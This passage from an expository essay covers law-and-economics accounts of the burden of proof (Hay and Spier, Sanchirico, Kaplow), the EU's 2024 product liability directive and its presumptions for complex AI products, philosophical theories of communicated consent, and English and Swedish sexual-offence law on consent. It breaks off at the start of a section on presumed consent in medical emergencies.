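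A court usually knows something about the case before either side proves anything, and this can change the probability that the defendant was careless. In Hay and Spier's example, people take proper care 90% of the time and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. The plaintiff should then bear the burden unless what the court already knows is more than six times as likely after carelessness as after care. A failed operation doesn't meet that test, because operations often fail even when the surgeon is careful. A clamp left inside the patient probably does, which in this model makes it the fact that triggers a presumption. Courts in such cases often require the surgeon to produce evidence of care.

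Hay and Spier think the same two considerations explain many familiar rules. Posted letters nearly always arrive, which supports the presumption that they were received. American taxpayers usually have to support their own figures in tax court, because they know their finances better than the government does. A debtor who claims to have paid must prove it, since producing a receipt is easier than proving that no payment came.

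The choice of who must produce evidence is separate from the standard of proof. Suppose the driver and the garage each have a copy of an undisputed video of the accident, and everyone knows the garage will lose if nobody shows it. If the garage doesn't show the video, the court can infer that it shows carelessness, even if the standard of proof is 99%. The court can infer this only because the rule gave the garage a reason to show the video.

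### Why the person who sues usually has to prove the case

The traditional reason for putting the burden on plaintiffs is that people who set the courts in motion should have to justify the expense. Hay replies in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* that a garage sued over a dent could have avoided the lawsuit by paying for the dent, so it is just as responsible for the expense.

He adds a stronger argument for putting the burden on defendants. If drivers know whether their claims are good, and every dispute goes to trial, only drivers with good claims will sue. If they must prove those claims, they have to pay for evidence in every case. If the garage bore the burden instead, it would have no evidence to present, the driver would win, and nobody would spend anything on evidence.

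Hay resolves this puzzle in two ways. Drivers may not know whether their claims are good, so some will sue by mistake. Drivers with bad claims may also sue in the hope of a settlement. If the garage would have to spend $100 to prove that its staff were careful, a driver with an old dent can demand $80 to drop the claim, and the garage may well pay. Putting the burden of proof on the driver removes this threat, because the garage no longer has to spend $100 to defeat a claim that has no evidence behind it.

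Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treats the burden of proof as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A court learns whether a case was worth hearing only after the expense of hearing it, but plaintiffs have a fair idea beforehand. If the court announces that plaintiffs who fail to prove their case with enough certainty will recover nothing, those with weak cases will not sue.

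Suppose a hearing costs $6,000 and leaves the court certain that the defendant owes $10,000. Without the hearing the plaintiff would have received nothing, so it corrected a $10,000 error and was worth the money. If the hearing instead leaves the court thinking that $2,000 and $18,000 are equally likely, any award between those figures will be wrong by $8,000 on average. The hearing has reduced the expected error by only $2,000, which is less than it cost, so on Sanchirico's measure the court should not have held it.

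Sanchirico's account explains why plaintiffs need more than a plausible case, and it does so without assuming that awarding too much is worse than awarding too little. It also implies that courts should demand more certainty when hearings are expensive or claims are small, but Sanchirico admits that courts don't seem to do this. Because he counts only the accuracy of awards, he leaves out how the rule affects conduct. For example, a garage may take less care with customers' cars once it learns that nobody can afford to sue it over a dent.

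### Deterring harmful acts and chilling useful ones

Hay and Spier argue that moving the burden from the driver to the garage need not make the garage any more careful. Their evidence is perfect, so the garage pays if its staff were careless and not otherwise, whoever has to produce it. (They also assume that the law requires only precautions that are worth their cost, and they make no claim about how far the result holds in practice.)

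Evidence is imperfect, so careful people sometimes lose in court, and they know this when they decide how to act. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) argues that courts should set the standard of proof with those earlier decisions in mind. He thinks the probability that a particular defendant did something wrong is mostly a separate issue.

In a hypothetical example, two kinds of factory stand on a river. Some can save money by dumping toxic waste, and others release harmless dyed water that looks much the same. Inspectors stop a fraction of each kind. A tribunal then judges how strongly the evidence points to toxic waste and fines every factory whose evidence is above a threshold. Toxic waste usually leaves stronger evidence than dye, but some dye leaves stronger evidence than some toxic waste. A factory's expected penalty is the chance that inspectors stop it, times the chance that the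 tribunal then fines it, times the fine. Each factory discharges if it would gain more than its expected penalty.

Lowering the threshold raises the expected penalty for both kinds of factory. Some stop dumping poison, which Kaplow calls deterrence, and some stop releasing dye, which he calls chilling. Chilling occurs in practice when doctors turn away high-risk patients for fear of being sued. The table uses Kaplow's figures for penalties, gains and harm, but the numbers of factories are invented.

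| | Toxic waste | Harmless dye |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected penalty before and after** | $100, then $110 | $10, then $12 |
| **Factories that stop** | Those gaining $100 to $110 | Those gaining $10 to $12 |
| **Effect of each one stopping** | $300 of harm avoided, about $105 of gain lost | About $11 of gain lost |
| **Number that stop** | 10 | 100 |
| **Total effect** | $1,950 better | $1,100 worse |

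The tribunal should lower its threshold here because the added deterrence is worth more than the chilling costs. If 200 dye factories stopped instead of 100, the loss would be $2,200 and the threshold should stay where it is. At the best threshold, a further small reduction would do as much harm as good.

Seven quantities determine where that point is. Six of them are three quantities measured for each of the two kinds of act: how much the expected penalty rises, how many people are close enough to the margin to change their minds, and how much those people gain from acting. The seventh is the harm that the harmful act does to others.

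Under the preponderance standard, the tribunal instead decides whether the defendant is more likely than not to have done wrong. Suppose 20 dumpers and 100 dye factories come before the tribunal, and evidence of a certain strength turns up in 10% of the dumping cases and 5% of the dye cases. Two dumpers and five dye factories will then have such evidence against them. The probability that any one of these seven is a dumper is 2/7, or about 0.29, so the tribunal must clear them all.

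But that probability doesn't show how many factories would stop dumping if the tribunal fined people on such evidence, how much poison would stay out of the river, or how many dye works would close. If the poison is deadly and the dye works would stay open anyway, fining all seven might do more good. If the waste is only slightly unpleasant and the dye works employ half the town, the tribunal might need much stronger evidence than the preponderance standard requires. The threshold formula W/(W + M) accounts for how bad each error is, but it also starts from the probability in the case at hand and treats people's conduct as fixed.

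Kaplow accepts something close to that formula for decisions about the future, such as whether to approve a drug or allow a merger. In these cases the authority is choosing what will happen next, as a doctor does when deciding whether to operate, rather than punishing past conduct. The borrower at the shed is in much the same position.

Kaplow's model also shows that a higher standard of proof can produce more wrongful findings of liability. Suppose that 100 careful surgeons perform a risky operation and courts wrongly hold 10% of them liable, which makes ten mistakes. A higher standard cuts the error rate to 6%, but the lower risk of liability leads 300 careful surgeons to perform the operation, so the courts make 18 mistakes. Similarly, if a higher standard weakens deterrence of crime, there are more crimes to investigate, and more investigations can implicate more innocent people. Kaplow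 claims only that nobody should assume a higher standard reduces wrongful findings, not that it always increases them.

### Replies to Kaplow

Some earlier economic models seemed to show that the preponderance standard was best for deterrence. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, explains that these models included only people deciding whether to do something harmful. They therefore counted how punishing the innocent makes good behaviour less rewarding, but not how it drives people out of useful activities. He adds that the rule they recommend is not really the preponderance standard, because it depends on how likely the evidence is given what a person did and ignores how many guilty and innocent people come to court.

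A more obvious objection is that nobody knows the seven quantities. Kaplow concedes that they are hard to measure and vary from one kind of case to another, but replies that the preponderance standard, taken seriously, needs almost the same information. To work out the figure of 2/7, the tribunal had to know how many factories of each kind come before it and how often each produces such evidence. Those numbers of factories depend on how many the expected penalty has already deterred. The only extra information Kaplow's approach needs is the size of the harm, which courts already estimate when they award damages.

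This answer is only partly convincing. A tribunal with good records can count the factories that appear before it under the present rule, but Kaplow's rule requires it to predict how many would appear under a different one. Records of past cases don't show which factory owners were close to deciding differently. Kaplow's argument works better as advice to legislators, who can commission research on a whole industry, than as an instruction to a jury.

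Others object to the aim itself. The legal scholar Mike Redmayne, whom Kaplow cites as an opponent, considers effects on accident rates and safety costs irrelevant to what the parties have a right to. On Kaplow's approach, the tribunal might fine all seven factories in the example even though five released only dye. Those five could complain that they were being fined to deter others. The same objection applies in the example of the prisoners in the yard, though it has less force when the penalty is a modest fine.

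Kaplow's model offers some help to people who dislike punishing on weak evidence. A government can raise both the fine and the standard of proof, so that dumping is no more attractive than before but fewer dye works give up. This works only if factories can afford the larger fine, and a factory fined by mistake suffers much more.

### The European Union's revised product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. Under Article 10, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several presumptions make this easier, since sometimes only the manufacturer understands the product.

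Suppose Marta's robot lawnmower cuts her foot and she sues the maker. The court must presume that the mower is defective if she establishes any one of these:

- the maker failed to disclose relevant evidence that the court required it to hand over;
- the mower breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use, for instance because the mower left the lawn and climbed the patio steps.

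To obtain a disclosure order, she needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. Separately, if she has shown that the blade doesn't stop when the mower tips over, and her cut is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the cut.

The case is harder if the mower stayed on the lawn but failed to recognise a foot. The maker has handed over its data, yet nobody outside the company can say exactly why the software made the mistake. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold. Marta must face "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and she must show that what she cannot fully prove is at least likely.

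Complexity matters because courts in many European countries require a high degree of probability in civil cases. The recitals, or explanatory preamble, to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) state that this would often defeat the right to compensation. They give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under the recitals, a claimant should not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system or how those workings make causation hard to prove. The directive does not define "likely" as a numerical probability. In Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, the provision may change little.

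The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It can dispute the facts that trigger the presumption, for example by arguing that Marta's difficulties are not excessive because the data it disclosed are easy to interpret. It can also dispute the presumed fact by showing that the mower was in its charging dock when she got hurt. Even if she proves everything, the maker is generally not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

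The directive counts software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems and programs used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A maker that can still send out updates remains responsible for defects caused by a bad update or the lack of a necessary safety update. The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will not owe compensation under the directive for money the agent loses. A customer would need another legal ground, such as a contract.

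Hay and Spier's model supports much of this design. The maker can get the evidence far more cheaply, but many mower accidents are presumably the user's fault, so a maker that had to prove its innocence after every injury would waste a lot of money. The directive helps the claimant only when there is a triggering fact, such as an obvious malfunction. Kaplow would also ask which useful products companies will now withhold because they cannot explain how the products work. According to the recitals, the revision will encourage the use of new technology. Nobody has evidence either way yet, and the European Commission's first evaluation is not due until December 2030.

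The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which left products launched on 9 December under neither set of rules, so a correction in May 2026 changed the date. A summary on the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* page still has the original wording.

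Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary national laws. Austria will probably be late, because its government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said that the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

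### Who keeps records, and who hides or forges them

Hay and Spier explain the rule about debts by the fact that debtors have receipts, but debtors also have receipts because of the rule. Anyone who expects to bear a burden of production has a reason to create evidence long before a dispute and to store it where they can find it.

People who expect the other side to bear the burden have the opposite incentive. If Marta had to prove everything without help, the mower's maker might prefer to keep no logs, since they could reveal a defect she would never find by herself. The directive counters this by creating a presumption against a maker that fails to disclose evidence, which the recitals describe as an incentive. The recitals apply the same presumption when a product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation.

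The rules still leave a loophole, because a court can order a maker to disclose only evidence the maker has. If no law requires robot mowers to keep logs, a maker that never recorded anything has nothing to disclose and so triggers neither presumption. Marta may still be able to use the provision on excessive difficulties, but she will have less evidence that a defect is likely. A legislature that wants the evidence to exist therefore has to require makers to keep records as well as disclose them.

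When the burden of proof falls on the side that holds the evidence, that side gains nothing by hiding it, because it loses if it stays silent. But it also has a reason to manufacture evidence. Hay and Spier set this problem aside by assuming that if one party presents the evidence selectively, the other will supply the rest. That assumption fails when the garage owns the only camera. If the garage must either prove it took care or pay for a new door panel, it may be tempted to cut the film or write up an inspection that never took place.

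Records are more trustworthy when people make them before they know who will need them. Car rental companies ask the customer to sign a sheet listing existing scratches at the start of the rental, when neither side knows whether there will be a dispute. The sheet costs almost nothing, and each side keeps a copy, so if one changes theirs, the other can show it.

The custom on the borrower's street has similar effects. If neighbors may not borrow tools until the owner offers them, a careful borrower will ask for the offer in a text message, and a dishonest one has a reason to forge a note on the shed door. If they may borrow until the owner refuses, an owner who objects has to put up a sign, and a dishonest borrower has a reason to take it down.

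## Presuming non-consent and what counts as showing consent

By custom, people leave tools alone until the owner offers them, which presumes non-consent. They follow the same rule for bodies, homes and diaries. For example, people don't think a surgeon may remove a stranger's mole just because the stranger never objected.

An owner knows his own mind and can easily say no, but if he bore the burden, he would have to say it to everyone. Suppose each of forty neighbours might want to borrow any of his twenty tools, and he would welcome one in a hundred of these 800 possible loans. He would have to rule out 792 loans in advance if silence meant yes, whereas only eight would need his permission if silence meant no. Even if asking were ten times as much trouble as refusing, presuming non-consent would be far less trouble overall. Hay and Spier's parking garage example works the same way, since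 a burden takes less effort when it falls on the side that will seldom have to meet it.

The person who wants to intrude also knows what he is planning, and the other person often doesn't. A woman who hasn't noticed a photographer with a long lens can't object in advance, but he can ask her. She loses her privacy if he wrongly guesses that she would agree, whereas he loses a picture if he wrongly holds back.

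People touch each other without asking when they squeeze past to get off a train or tap a stranger on the shoulder to return a dropped glove. In *Collins v. Wilcock* (1984), an English court held that contact is not battery if it is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life". The court treated this as a general exception rather than as implied consent, and held that it did not cover a policewoman who took hold of a woman walking away from her questions. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about property in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013). It held that custom allows visitors to walk up to a front door and knock, but does not allow the police to bring a drug-sniffing dog.

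The reasons for presuming non-consent are weak in everyday cases such as tapping a stranger's shoulder. Asking first interrupts the stranger as much as the tap does, and wrongly assuming consent does almost no harm. Anyone who objects to being touched can still say so, and others must then not touch them. The reasons are stronger for surgery, sex or a search of someone's bedroom, where the inconvenience of asking is trivial compared with the harm of a mistake.

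### Arnold, Beth and the surgery

If people need consent before they intrude on someone, somebody has to decide what counts as consent. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, approaches this by working out what consent is for. (Renée Jørgensen published as Bolinger until about 2021.) She imagines a world without consent, in which surgery on someone is permissible if that person stably and autonomously wants it, and otherwise violates their rights. In her example, Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he does not strictly need but that would probably improve his life.

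Beth would like to help, but people are bad judges of what they want. Arnold may discover partway through that he never really wanted the operation, or he may have been insincere from the start. In either case Beth will have seriously wronged him, and she may have to compensate him. His assurances make this less likely but don't rule it out. Declining wrongs nobody, so she may reasonably do that, and Arnold goes without his operation.

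Consent is supposed to solve the problem by letting Arnold take over the risk. Once he has consented, Beth does not violate his rights even if he turns out to have been wrong about his own desires. But if consent is a private decision in Arnold's mind, he could sign the form and say "please operate, I understand the risks" without having made it. Beth cannot see whether he has, so she still risks violating his rights. Bolinger calls this "normative opacity". It means that well-meaning people cannot avoid violating rights by accident, and that everyone else has to work out who should bear the loss when they do.

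She concludes that consent must be observable, and she models consent on promising. Someone who says "I promise to drive you to the airport" has to do it, even if they never meant to. On her account, a person can consent in two ways. The first is to do whatever the correct theory of ordinary, sincere consent requires, though she does not say which theory is correct. The second is to communicate consent and not cancel the communication, but this gives the other person permission only if their best available evidence does not undermine it.

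People can therefore consent without intending to. In Bolinger's example, a distracted car owner tells a flatmate to borrow the car for the weekend and explains where the key hangs. When the flatmate takes the car, the owner cannot fairly complain of a violated right, because the owner made the consent look exactly as if it were intended. So public behaviour can create objective permission, not just evidence of it.

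The story of Beth slightly overstates the problem. Real surgeons operate without knowing which theory of consent is true, and few would stop because one patient in a thousand might sign a form without having decided. But even if the risk is too small to deter Beth, someone must bear the loss when a patient who signed had not decided, and Bolinger gives a plausible answer about who should.

### Publicity and burdens

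Bolinger's account would be unacceptable if people could waive their rights by a careless gesture, so she sets two conditions that behaviour must meet to count as communicating consent.

- **Publicity:** it must be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour communicates consent to the act in question. Most members must know this and reasonably expect the others to know it.
- **Burdens:** everyone must generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue cost.

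It is fair to hold people to what their behaviour communicates if they could have known what it meant and could have avoided it. Telling a flatmate to take the car meets both conditions. Wearing a short skirt cannot communicate consent to sex, because women would have to give up a whole way of dressing to avoid sending that signal. In judging whether a behaviour is avoidable, Bolinger counts what a person would have to give up over a lifetime, not just the trouble of avoiding it once.

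On her account, what a behaviour communicates depends on how the community uses it, not on the speaker's intention or the listener's interpretation. She borrows from the philosopher Brian Skyrms the idea that a signal is anything that, given this use, should make an observer more confident of some fact. Context can cancel a signal. In parts of the American Midwest, a siren means that someone has sighted a tornado, except at eleven on Tuesday mornings, when it is a test. A threat cancels a signal of consent in a similar way. If Beth threatens Arnold until he signs, she knows that his signature is no sign of willingness, and she has also made the consequences of refusing too severe for him not to sign.

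Bolinger's hardest case is Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand without knowing that this counts as a bid. Bolinger thinks the auctioneer may record the bid unless he can tell that Adele doesn't understand. Visitors must learn the local conventions or make their ignorance plain, because otherwise nobody could rely on a raised hand. This is harsh on Adele, but a mistaken bid can usually be undone. Bolinger makes the burdens condition stricter as mistakes become more serious, so it is easier to accidentally lend a car than to accidentally consent to an operation.

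The requirement that signals of consent be public is stricter in larger groups. Two flatmates can agree that a key left on the table means "take the car", but a judge cannot know about their arrangement. A private signal may therefore change what one flatmate owes the other without changing what a court should enforce. Bolinger writes, "If pressed, the law should assume permission is absent."

### When a clearer answer is a question away

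A signal can meet both conditions and still be too weak to act on when asking is easy. Suppose again that using the saw without permission would be three times as bad as losing the fence, so the threshold for acting is 0.75. An 80% chance of permission, based on the neighbour's remark, would then be enough if the borrower couldn't ask. But if the neighbour is at home, and crossing the road to ask him would be one twentieth as bad as losing the fence, the borrower should ask first.

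| Choice | Expected cost, if losing the fence costs 1 |
|---|---|
| **Take the tools on the strength of the remark** | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| **Leave the tools** | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| **Ask, and do as the neighbour says** | 0.05 |

Asking is clearly best, even though the remark clears the threshold for acting.

Bolinger reaches the same result from a requirement of good faith. A person can shift the blame for a mistake onto someone else's behaviour only if they were honestly trying to find out what that person wanted. If a mistake would do serious harm, mostly to the other person, someone who ignores an easy way to find out is not honestly trying. For example, friendliness, apparent flirting and apparent interest are together a weak signal that somebody will agree to intimacy, and nobody may rely on them, because it is easy to ask.

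In her main version, someone who could easily ask but doesn't gets no permission from a weak signal. In a footnote she allows a milder version, in which they get the permission but deserve blame for not checking. The milder version seems better for small matters. If two neighbours hear the same offer of a ladder, they should not have different rights to it merely because only one of them has a phone to check with.

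### The mixed-up consent form

Sometimes people look for good evidence of consent and it misleads them. In Bolinger's example, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form with a patient's signature on it and says he saw the patient sign. But there has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed the form nor agrees to the surgery. The doctor has excellent reason to believe that the patient consented, and nobody should blame her for operating. Bolinger holds that she still violates the patient's rights and owes compensation.

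She calls the doctor's mistake a rational error, because the evidence supported it. She calls an error reasonable when the person whose rights are at stake caused it by doing something that communicates consent and meets both conditions. If the patient had signed the form without meaning to consent, and had given no sign of confusion, the error would have been reasonable. The doctor would then have had permission, and the patient could not have complained of a rights violation. The names are confusing, since most people would call both mistakes reasonable, but they distinguish whether the evidence was good from whether the person who suffers did anything to cause the mistake. Courts and ordinary people often confuse these two questions.

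The distinction also applies to the note on the shed door. If a teenager forged it, the neighbour did nothing to mislead the borrower, so the borrower owes him for any damage. If the neighbour wrote it as a joke and forgot to take it down, he bears the loss.

Bolinger would make the blameless doctor pay because somebody must bear the cost, and the patient has even less to do with the mistake than the doctor does. The doctor could reasonably ask the hospital to reimburse her if its filing caused the mix-up. However, the example shows that observable signals still leave some uncertainty, since a genuine form and a mixed-up one look the same to the doctor. She can reduce the risk by asking the patient directly, which is one more reason to prefer the stronger signal.

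### The reply that only a person's own will can waive a right

Defenders of the attitudinal view, including the legal philosophers Heidi Hurd, Larry Alexander, Peter Westen and Kimberly Ferzan, think Bolinger concedes too much. On their view, a right protects its owner's control over what happens to them, so only the owner's decision can waive it. Words and signatures are evidence of that decision. If Arnold signs without having decided to allow the operation, Beth violates his rights by operating, but she is blameless because he misled her. If he has decided to allow it but told nobody, she does not violate his rights by operating, although she deserves blame if she had no good reason to think he agreed.

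Bolinger says that consent resembles promising, which clearly requires communication. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree that promises require communication but deny that consent does. Alexander and Ferzan prefer to compare consent to abandoning property, which they think an owner can do just by deciding to. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, replies that abandonment requires behaviour too, and doubts that the ethics of property can teach us much about sex. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, thinks these comparisons do not advance the debate, because each side chooses a normative power that works the way it already believes consent does.

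Dougherty holds that consent in serious matters requires communication. He considers a shy, inexperienced couple, Sid and Sara, who both want to have sex but don't tell each other. Sid correctly believes that Sara is willing, because he assumes she would refuse if she weren't. Alexander and colleagues object that on Dougherty's view the law would have to treat a man like Sid as just as culpable as one who knows that his partner is unwilling. Dougherty answers that acts can be wrong to different degrees. On his view, Sid acts wrongly, but far less so than the other man, and the law could give him a lighter penalty or none.

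In Renzo's example, a father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father cannot reach him, and decides to let him have the money so that the son will not become a thief. Renzo thinks this is consent, because it serves the father's interest in controlling what others owe him. But the son did not know about it, so the consent is "defective", and he still owes his father an apology, an explanation or some other amends. Renzo agrees with Bolinger that consent must also protect the recipient from becoming a wrongdoer by accident.

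The views differ most clearly when a person's mind and behaviour do not match:

| View | Willing, but has not communicated it | Communicated a yes, but did not mean it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudinal** | Permission, though the other person may deserve blame | No permission, though the other person may be blameless |
| **Dougherty** | No permission in serious matters | No permission |
| **Bolinger** | Depends on the theory of sincere consent | Permission, if the signal meets her conditions |

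In practice the attitudinal view and Bolinger's are closer than they look. An attitudinal theorist can say that Arnold has no fair claim to compensation if he signed the form himself, even though Beth violated his right. The two views still disagree about whether Beth did anything wrong. Bolinger argues that Beth needs to know whether she may operate while she is deciding, and she can't learn that from the prospect of being excused afterwards. This is convincing for a borrowed car, but it is harder to tell someone who agreed to an operation in a moment of confusion that nobody violated their rights. Strict conditions on what counts as showing consent make such cases rare, but her account cannot rule them out.

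### Unjust conventions and *Rewriting Rights*

A community can also have bad conventions for signaling consent. Douglas Husak and George Thomas (1992) used survey data to suggest that women often say "no" to sex while meaning to consent. They argued that if the practice is common enough, a man who ignores a refusal may be blameless. Bolinger replies that no such convention could communicate consent, however common it became. A woman who did not want sex could avoid sending the signal only by fighting, which is difficult and dangerous, so the convention fails the burdens condition.

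A man who has grown up with the convention may not know this. Bolinger would still hold him responsible, because excusing him leaves the whole burden on the women whose rights such men violate, and gives nobody a reason to change the convention. The law professor Aya Gruber objects that this amounts to punishing a few people at random in the hope of changing the world. Bolinger answers that she has in mind something closer to a civil claim for compensation, and is not proposing to make rational errors crimes.

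Jørgensen's book *Rewriting Rights* (2025) extends the argument from consent to promises and self-defence, and focuses on the bias in people's mistakes. Theorists usually advise someone who is unsure about another person's rights to make the morally best bet on the evidence, and excuse them if they did. *The Stakes of Taking a Social Approach to Rights* (Jorgensen 2022) calls this approach "badly wrong".

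Suppose, for example, that people in a village treat an open gate as permission to take a short cut through the garden. Of the hundred open gates, ninety belong to people who don't mind. The other ten belong to tenants who do mind but can't keep their gates shut, because their landlord won't fix the latches. Each walker can be 90% sure of being welcome, which may well be enough for a short cut. But the mistakes fall on the same ten households day after day, and no walker can prevent this by thinking harder about a particular gate. The village needs a different signal, such as a sign that says "come through".

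According to the publisher's description, reproduced in *Rewriting Rights* (Zeringue 2026), women and Black men suffer more than their share of such mistakes. The description compares the problem to safe driving. Even if every driver judges junctions carefully, the roads are dangerous unless drivers share a rule about who gives way. Jørgensen concludes that people owe each other more than careful judgement. They must also follow an adequately just norm for distributing the risk of mistakes and, where the existing norm is unjust, work to replace it, for example by protesting unjust acquittals and refusing to accept certain reasons as justifications.

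This adds to the cost formula, which treats all mistakes of the same kind alike and ignores who keeps suffering them. It is less helpful to someone who has to act before the norm has changed. That person can usually ask about consent, but in self-defence there may be no time to ask, and following a better norm that nobody else follows yet may protect no one. Critics are still discussing the book. Jørgensen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a session on it with Dougherty and Alec Walen in November 2025, and another at the American Philosophical Association in February 2026.

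### Sections 75 and 76 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003

In English criminal courts, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the complainant did not consent, as The Student Lawyer explains. The courts therefore do not presume non-consent, which is compatible with people presuming it when they decide whether to touch someone. Under both rules, whoever lacks sufficient evidence must not act, whether the act is touching someone or convicting a defendant.

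In England and Wales, under the UK Parliament's *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, people consent if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. For the main offences, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant did not reasonably believe that the other person consented. The University of Exeter's *Sexual offences definitions* quotes the test, under which the jury considers all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out. Before the Act, under *DPP v. Morgan* (1975), an honest belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable. The Student Lawyer's *The Sexual Offences Act 2003* welcomes the abolition of that rule. The change weakens the position of a defendant who could easily have asked but did not.

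Two sections then add presumptions for particular situations.

| | Triggering facts | Presumed facts | Can the defendant rebut them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 75** | The defendant did the act, one of six listed circumstances existed, and the defendant knew it | No consent, and no reasonable belief in consent | Yes |
| **Section 76** | The defendant did the act and practised one of two listed deceptions | No consent, and no belief in consent | No |

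The circumstances in section 75 are that:

- someone was using violence against the complainant, or making them fear it immediately;
- someone was doing the same to another person;
- the complainant was unlawfully detained and the defendant was not;
- the complainant was asleep or otherwise unconscious;
- a physical disability prevented the complainant from communicating whether they consented;
- someone had given the complainant, without their consent, a substance capable of stupefying or overpowering them.

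Suppose the prosecution proves that a man touched a woman sexually, that she was asleep, and that he knew it. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, the court must take it that she did not consent and that he did not reasonably believe she did, unless there is "sufficient evidence" to raise an issue about either. He therefore has a burden of production. If there is enough evidence on one of the two points, the presumption on that point lapses, and the prosecution must prove it to the jury beyond reasonable doubt. The burden of persuasion never moves to him. (He can also attack the triggering facts, for instance by arguing that she was awake.)

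A defendant needs only a little evidence to rebut the presumption, but a bare assertion is not enough. In *R v. Ciccarelli* (2011), a man charged with sexually assaulting a sleeping woman said he had believed that she consented. The Court of Appeal held that there must be some evidence, beyond the fanciful or speculative, that such a belief was reasonable. The Student Lawyer argues for a stronger presumption for people who are asleep. Olliers' *Consent in Rape Cases*, a law firm's guide, says flatly that a sleeping person cannot consent, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that evidence can rebut.

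Section 76 of the Act covers defendants who intentionally deceive the complainant about the nature or purpose of a sexual act, for example by pretending that a sexual touch is a medical examination. It also covers those who obtain consent by impersonating someone the complainant knows personally. Once the prosecution has proved the deception, no evidence about consent can help the defendant, so in effect consent obtained this way does not count.

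Because a conclusive presumption removes a defendant's main defence, judges read section 76 narrowly. *Limiting the scope of the conclusive presumptions in the Sexual Offences Act* (Wortley, 2013) discusses *R v. B* (2013), in which a man used false online identities to get his girlfriend to perform sexual acts on a webcam. The Court of Appeal held that section 76 did not apply because she knew the purpose of the acts was sexual. Other deceptions go to the jury under the general definition of consent. In *R v. McNally*, for instance, the court accepted that deception about gender could negate consent.

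### Sweden's law of 2018

Affirmative-consent rules go further by requiring that a person showed willingness, so the absence of a refusal is not enough. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why communication is needed for consent* (2016) explains that these rules merely enforce what morality already requires if consent must be communicated, but require more, as a precaution, if consent is an attitude. Someone who holds the attitudinal view could still support the precaution, because asking is easy and a mistake is grave. Bolinger favours affirmative standards for sex, and notes that they need not require a spoken "yes". California's definition, for example, is "positive cooperation in act or attitude".

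Sweden changed its definition of rape on 1 July 2018. Prosecutors previously had to prove violence, a threat, or exploitation of someone in a particularly vulnerable situation. They now have to prove that the other person did not take part voluntarily. When deciding whether participation was voluntary, courts must pay particular attention to whether the person expressed willingness by words, by actions or in some other way. Participation never counts as voluntary in some circumstances, such as when it results from violence or when the defendant improperly exploits the fact that the person is asleep. The reform also created a lesser offence, negligent rape, for people who are grossly negligent about whether the other person is willing.

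The Swedish Supreme Court first applied the new offence of negligent rape in 2019. It convicted a man who had shared a bed with a woman and had sex with her while she stayed passive, although he realised that she might be unwilling. Under a presumption of non-consent this is the right result, since he could not tell from her passivity whether she consented, and he could have asked.

The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention evaluated the law in 2020 and found that rape convictions had risen 75%, from 190 in 2017 to 333 in 2019. Courts convicted twelve people of negligent rape in 2019. Some of the convictions in these years concerned passive victims whom the old definition had not clearly protected. But reports to the police also rose over the same period, so the new definition may not account for the whole increase. The figures also do not measure whether people ask for consent more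 often or whether rape has become less common.

Critics of affirmative consent say that it makes defendants prove their innocence, and this can happen. In 2015 a Tennessee judge overturned a university's decision against a student, Corey Mock, because the university had in effect required him to prove that he had obtained consent. The Swedish law changes what the prosecutor has to prove, but not the burden or standard of proof. The prosecutor must still prove that participation was not voluntary and that the defendant either intended this or was grossly negligent about it, so an evenly balanced case ends in acquittal.

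The objection is fairer when it concerns evidence. If the prosecutor proves that a woman lay still and said nothing, the defendant will probably lose unless he can describe some sign of willingness, and after a private encounter he may have only his own word. Every defendant faces this kind of tactical burden once the evidence begins to point to guilt. The remaining worry is that the law would punish people for following conventions that everyone around them accepted. The American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, considered a lesser offence of sex without communicated consent, but its council decided against it in 2016 and defined consent as willingness. Sweden responds to the same worry by punishing careless mistakes about consent only when the carelessness is gross.

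## Presuming consent when a person cannot be asked

A presumption of non-consent works well when asking is easy, but a patient who reaches hospital unconscious and bleeding can't answer. If doctors had to wait for her consent, she might die of a wound she would have wanted them to close. The law therefore reverses the default in emergencies, and doctors may treat her unless they know that she refuses.

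The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) quotes the conditions for this exception from an American textbook:

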